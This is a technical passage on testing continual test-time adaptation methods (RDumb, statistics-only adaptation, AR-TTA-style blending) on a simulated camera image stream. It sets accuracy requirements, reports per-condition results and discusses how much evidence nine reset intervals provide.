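The test stream covers the whole time between inspections, which comes to 2.42 million images, or 37,800 steps. The builder assembles it from labelled source photographs, with a week each of four conditions. Outsiders cannot submit images to this camera, so the stream contains no hostile ones. The builder divides the run into windows of 100 batches, about 1.8 hours each, and sets three requirements before starting:

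1. In no window may accuracy be more than 5 points below the frozen model's.
2. Accuracy may not stay more than 2 points below the frozen model's for more than three windows in a row.
3. Average accuracy over the whole stream must be at least 1 point above both the frozen model's and that of statistics-only adaptation.

Each window has 6,400 images. If the adaptive and frozen models disagree on a fifth of them, the difference between their accuracies has a sampling error of about 0.6 points, so chance is very unlikely to produce a 5-point loss. Accuracies in the results below are in per cent.

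| Week | Frozen | Statistics-only | RDumb | RDumb's worst window, relative to frozen | Longest spell over 2 points below frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually changing weather | 61 | 68 | 74 | +4 points | none |
| Fog and rain in turn | 58 | 66 | 73 | +3 points | none |
| Clear weather | 90 | 87 | 89 | −4 points | 2 windows |
| Hours of a single class | 75 | 61 | 66 | −31 points | 6 windows |
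| Whole stream | 71.0 | 70.5 | 75.5 | −31 points | 6 windows |

RDumb easily meets the third requirement but fails the other two, so it fails the test. In the worst window, the frozen model scored 75%, RDumb 44% and statistics-only adaptation 41%. The learned scales and shifts were helping slightly, so a shorter reset interval would not fix the problem. If statistics-only adaptation had scored 73% in that window, the learned scales and shifts would have been at fault, and the builder could have tried a shorter interval or a lower learning rate.

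The builder therefore blends the stored and batch statistics, as AR-TTA does, and repeats the entire stream, because the change could reduce accuracy in fog. No window is now more than 4 points below the frozen model, no spell lasts longer than two windows, and the average rises to 77.5%. With the same blending, for a fair comparison, the statistics-only baseline averages 76.9%. Learning adds only 0.6 points, so the design still fails the third requirement. The builder would do better to use the blended statistics without learning, so that no learned errors can accumulate.

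Even a pass would have been limited evidence about each condition, because a week contains only nine complete reset intervals. If none of the nine went badly, and they were a random sample of that condition, the true share of bad intervals could still be as high as 28% at 95% confidence. Showing that the share is below 5% would take 59 intervals with no bad ones, or about 44 days of images for each condition.
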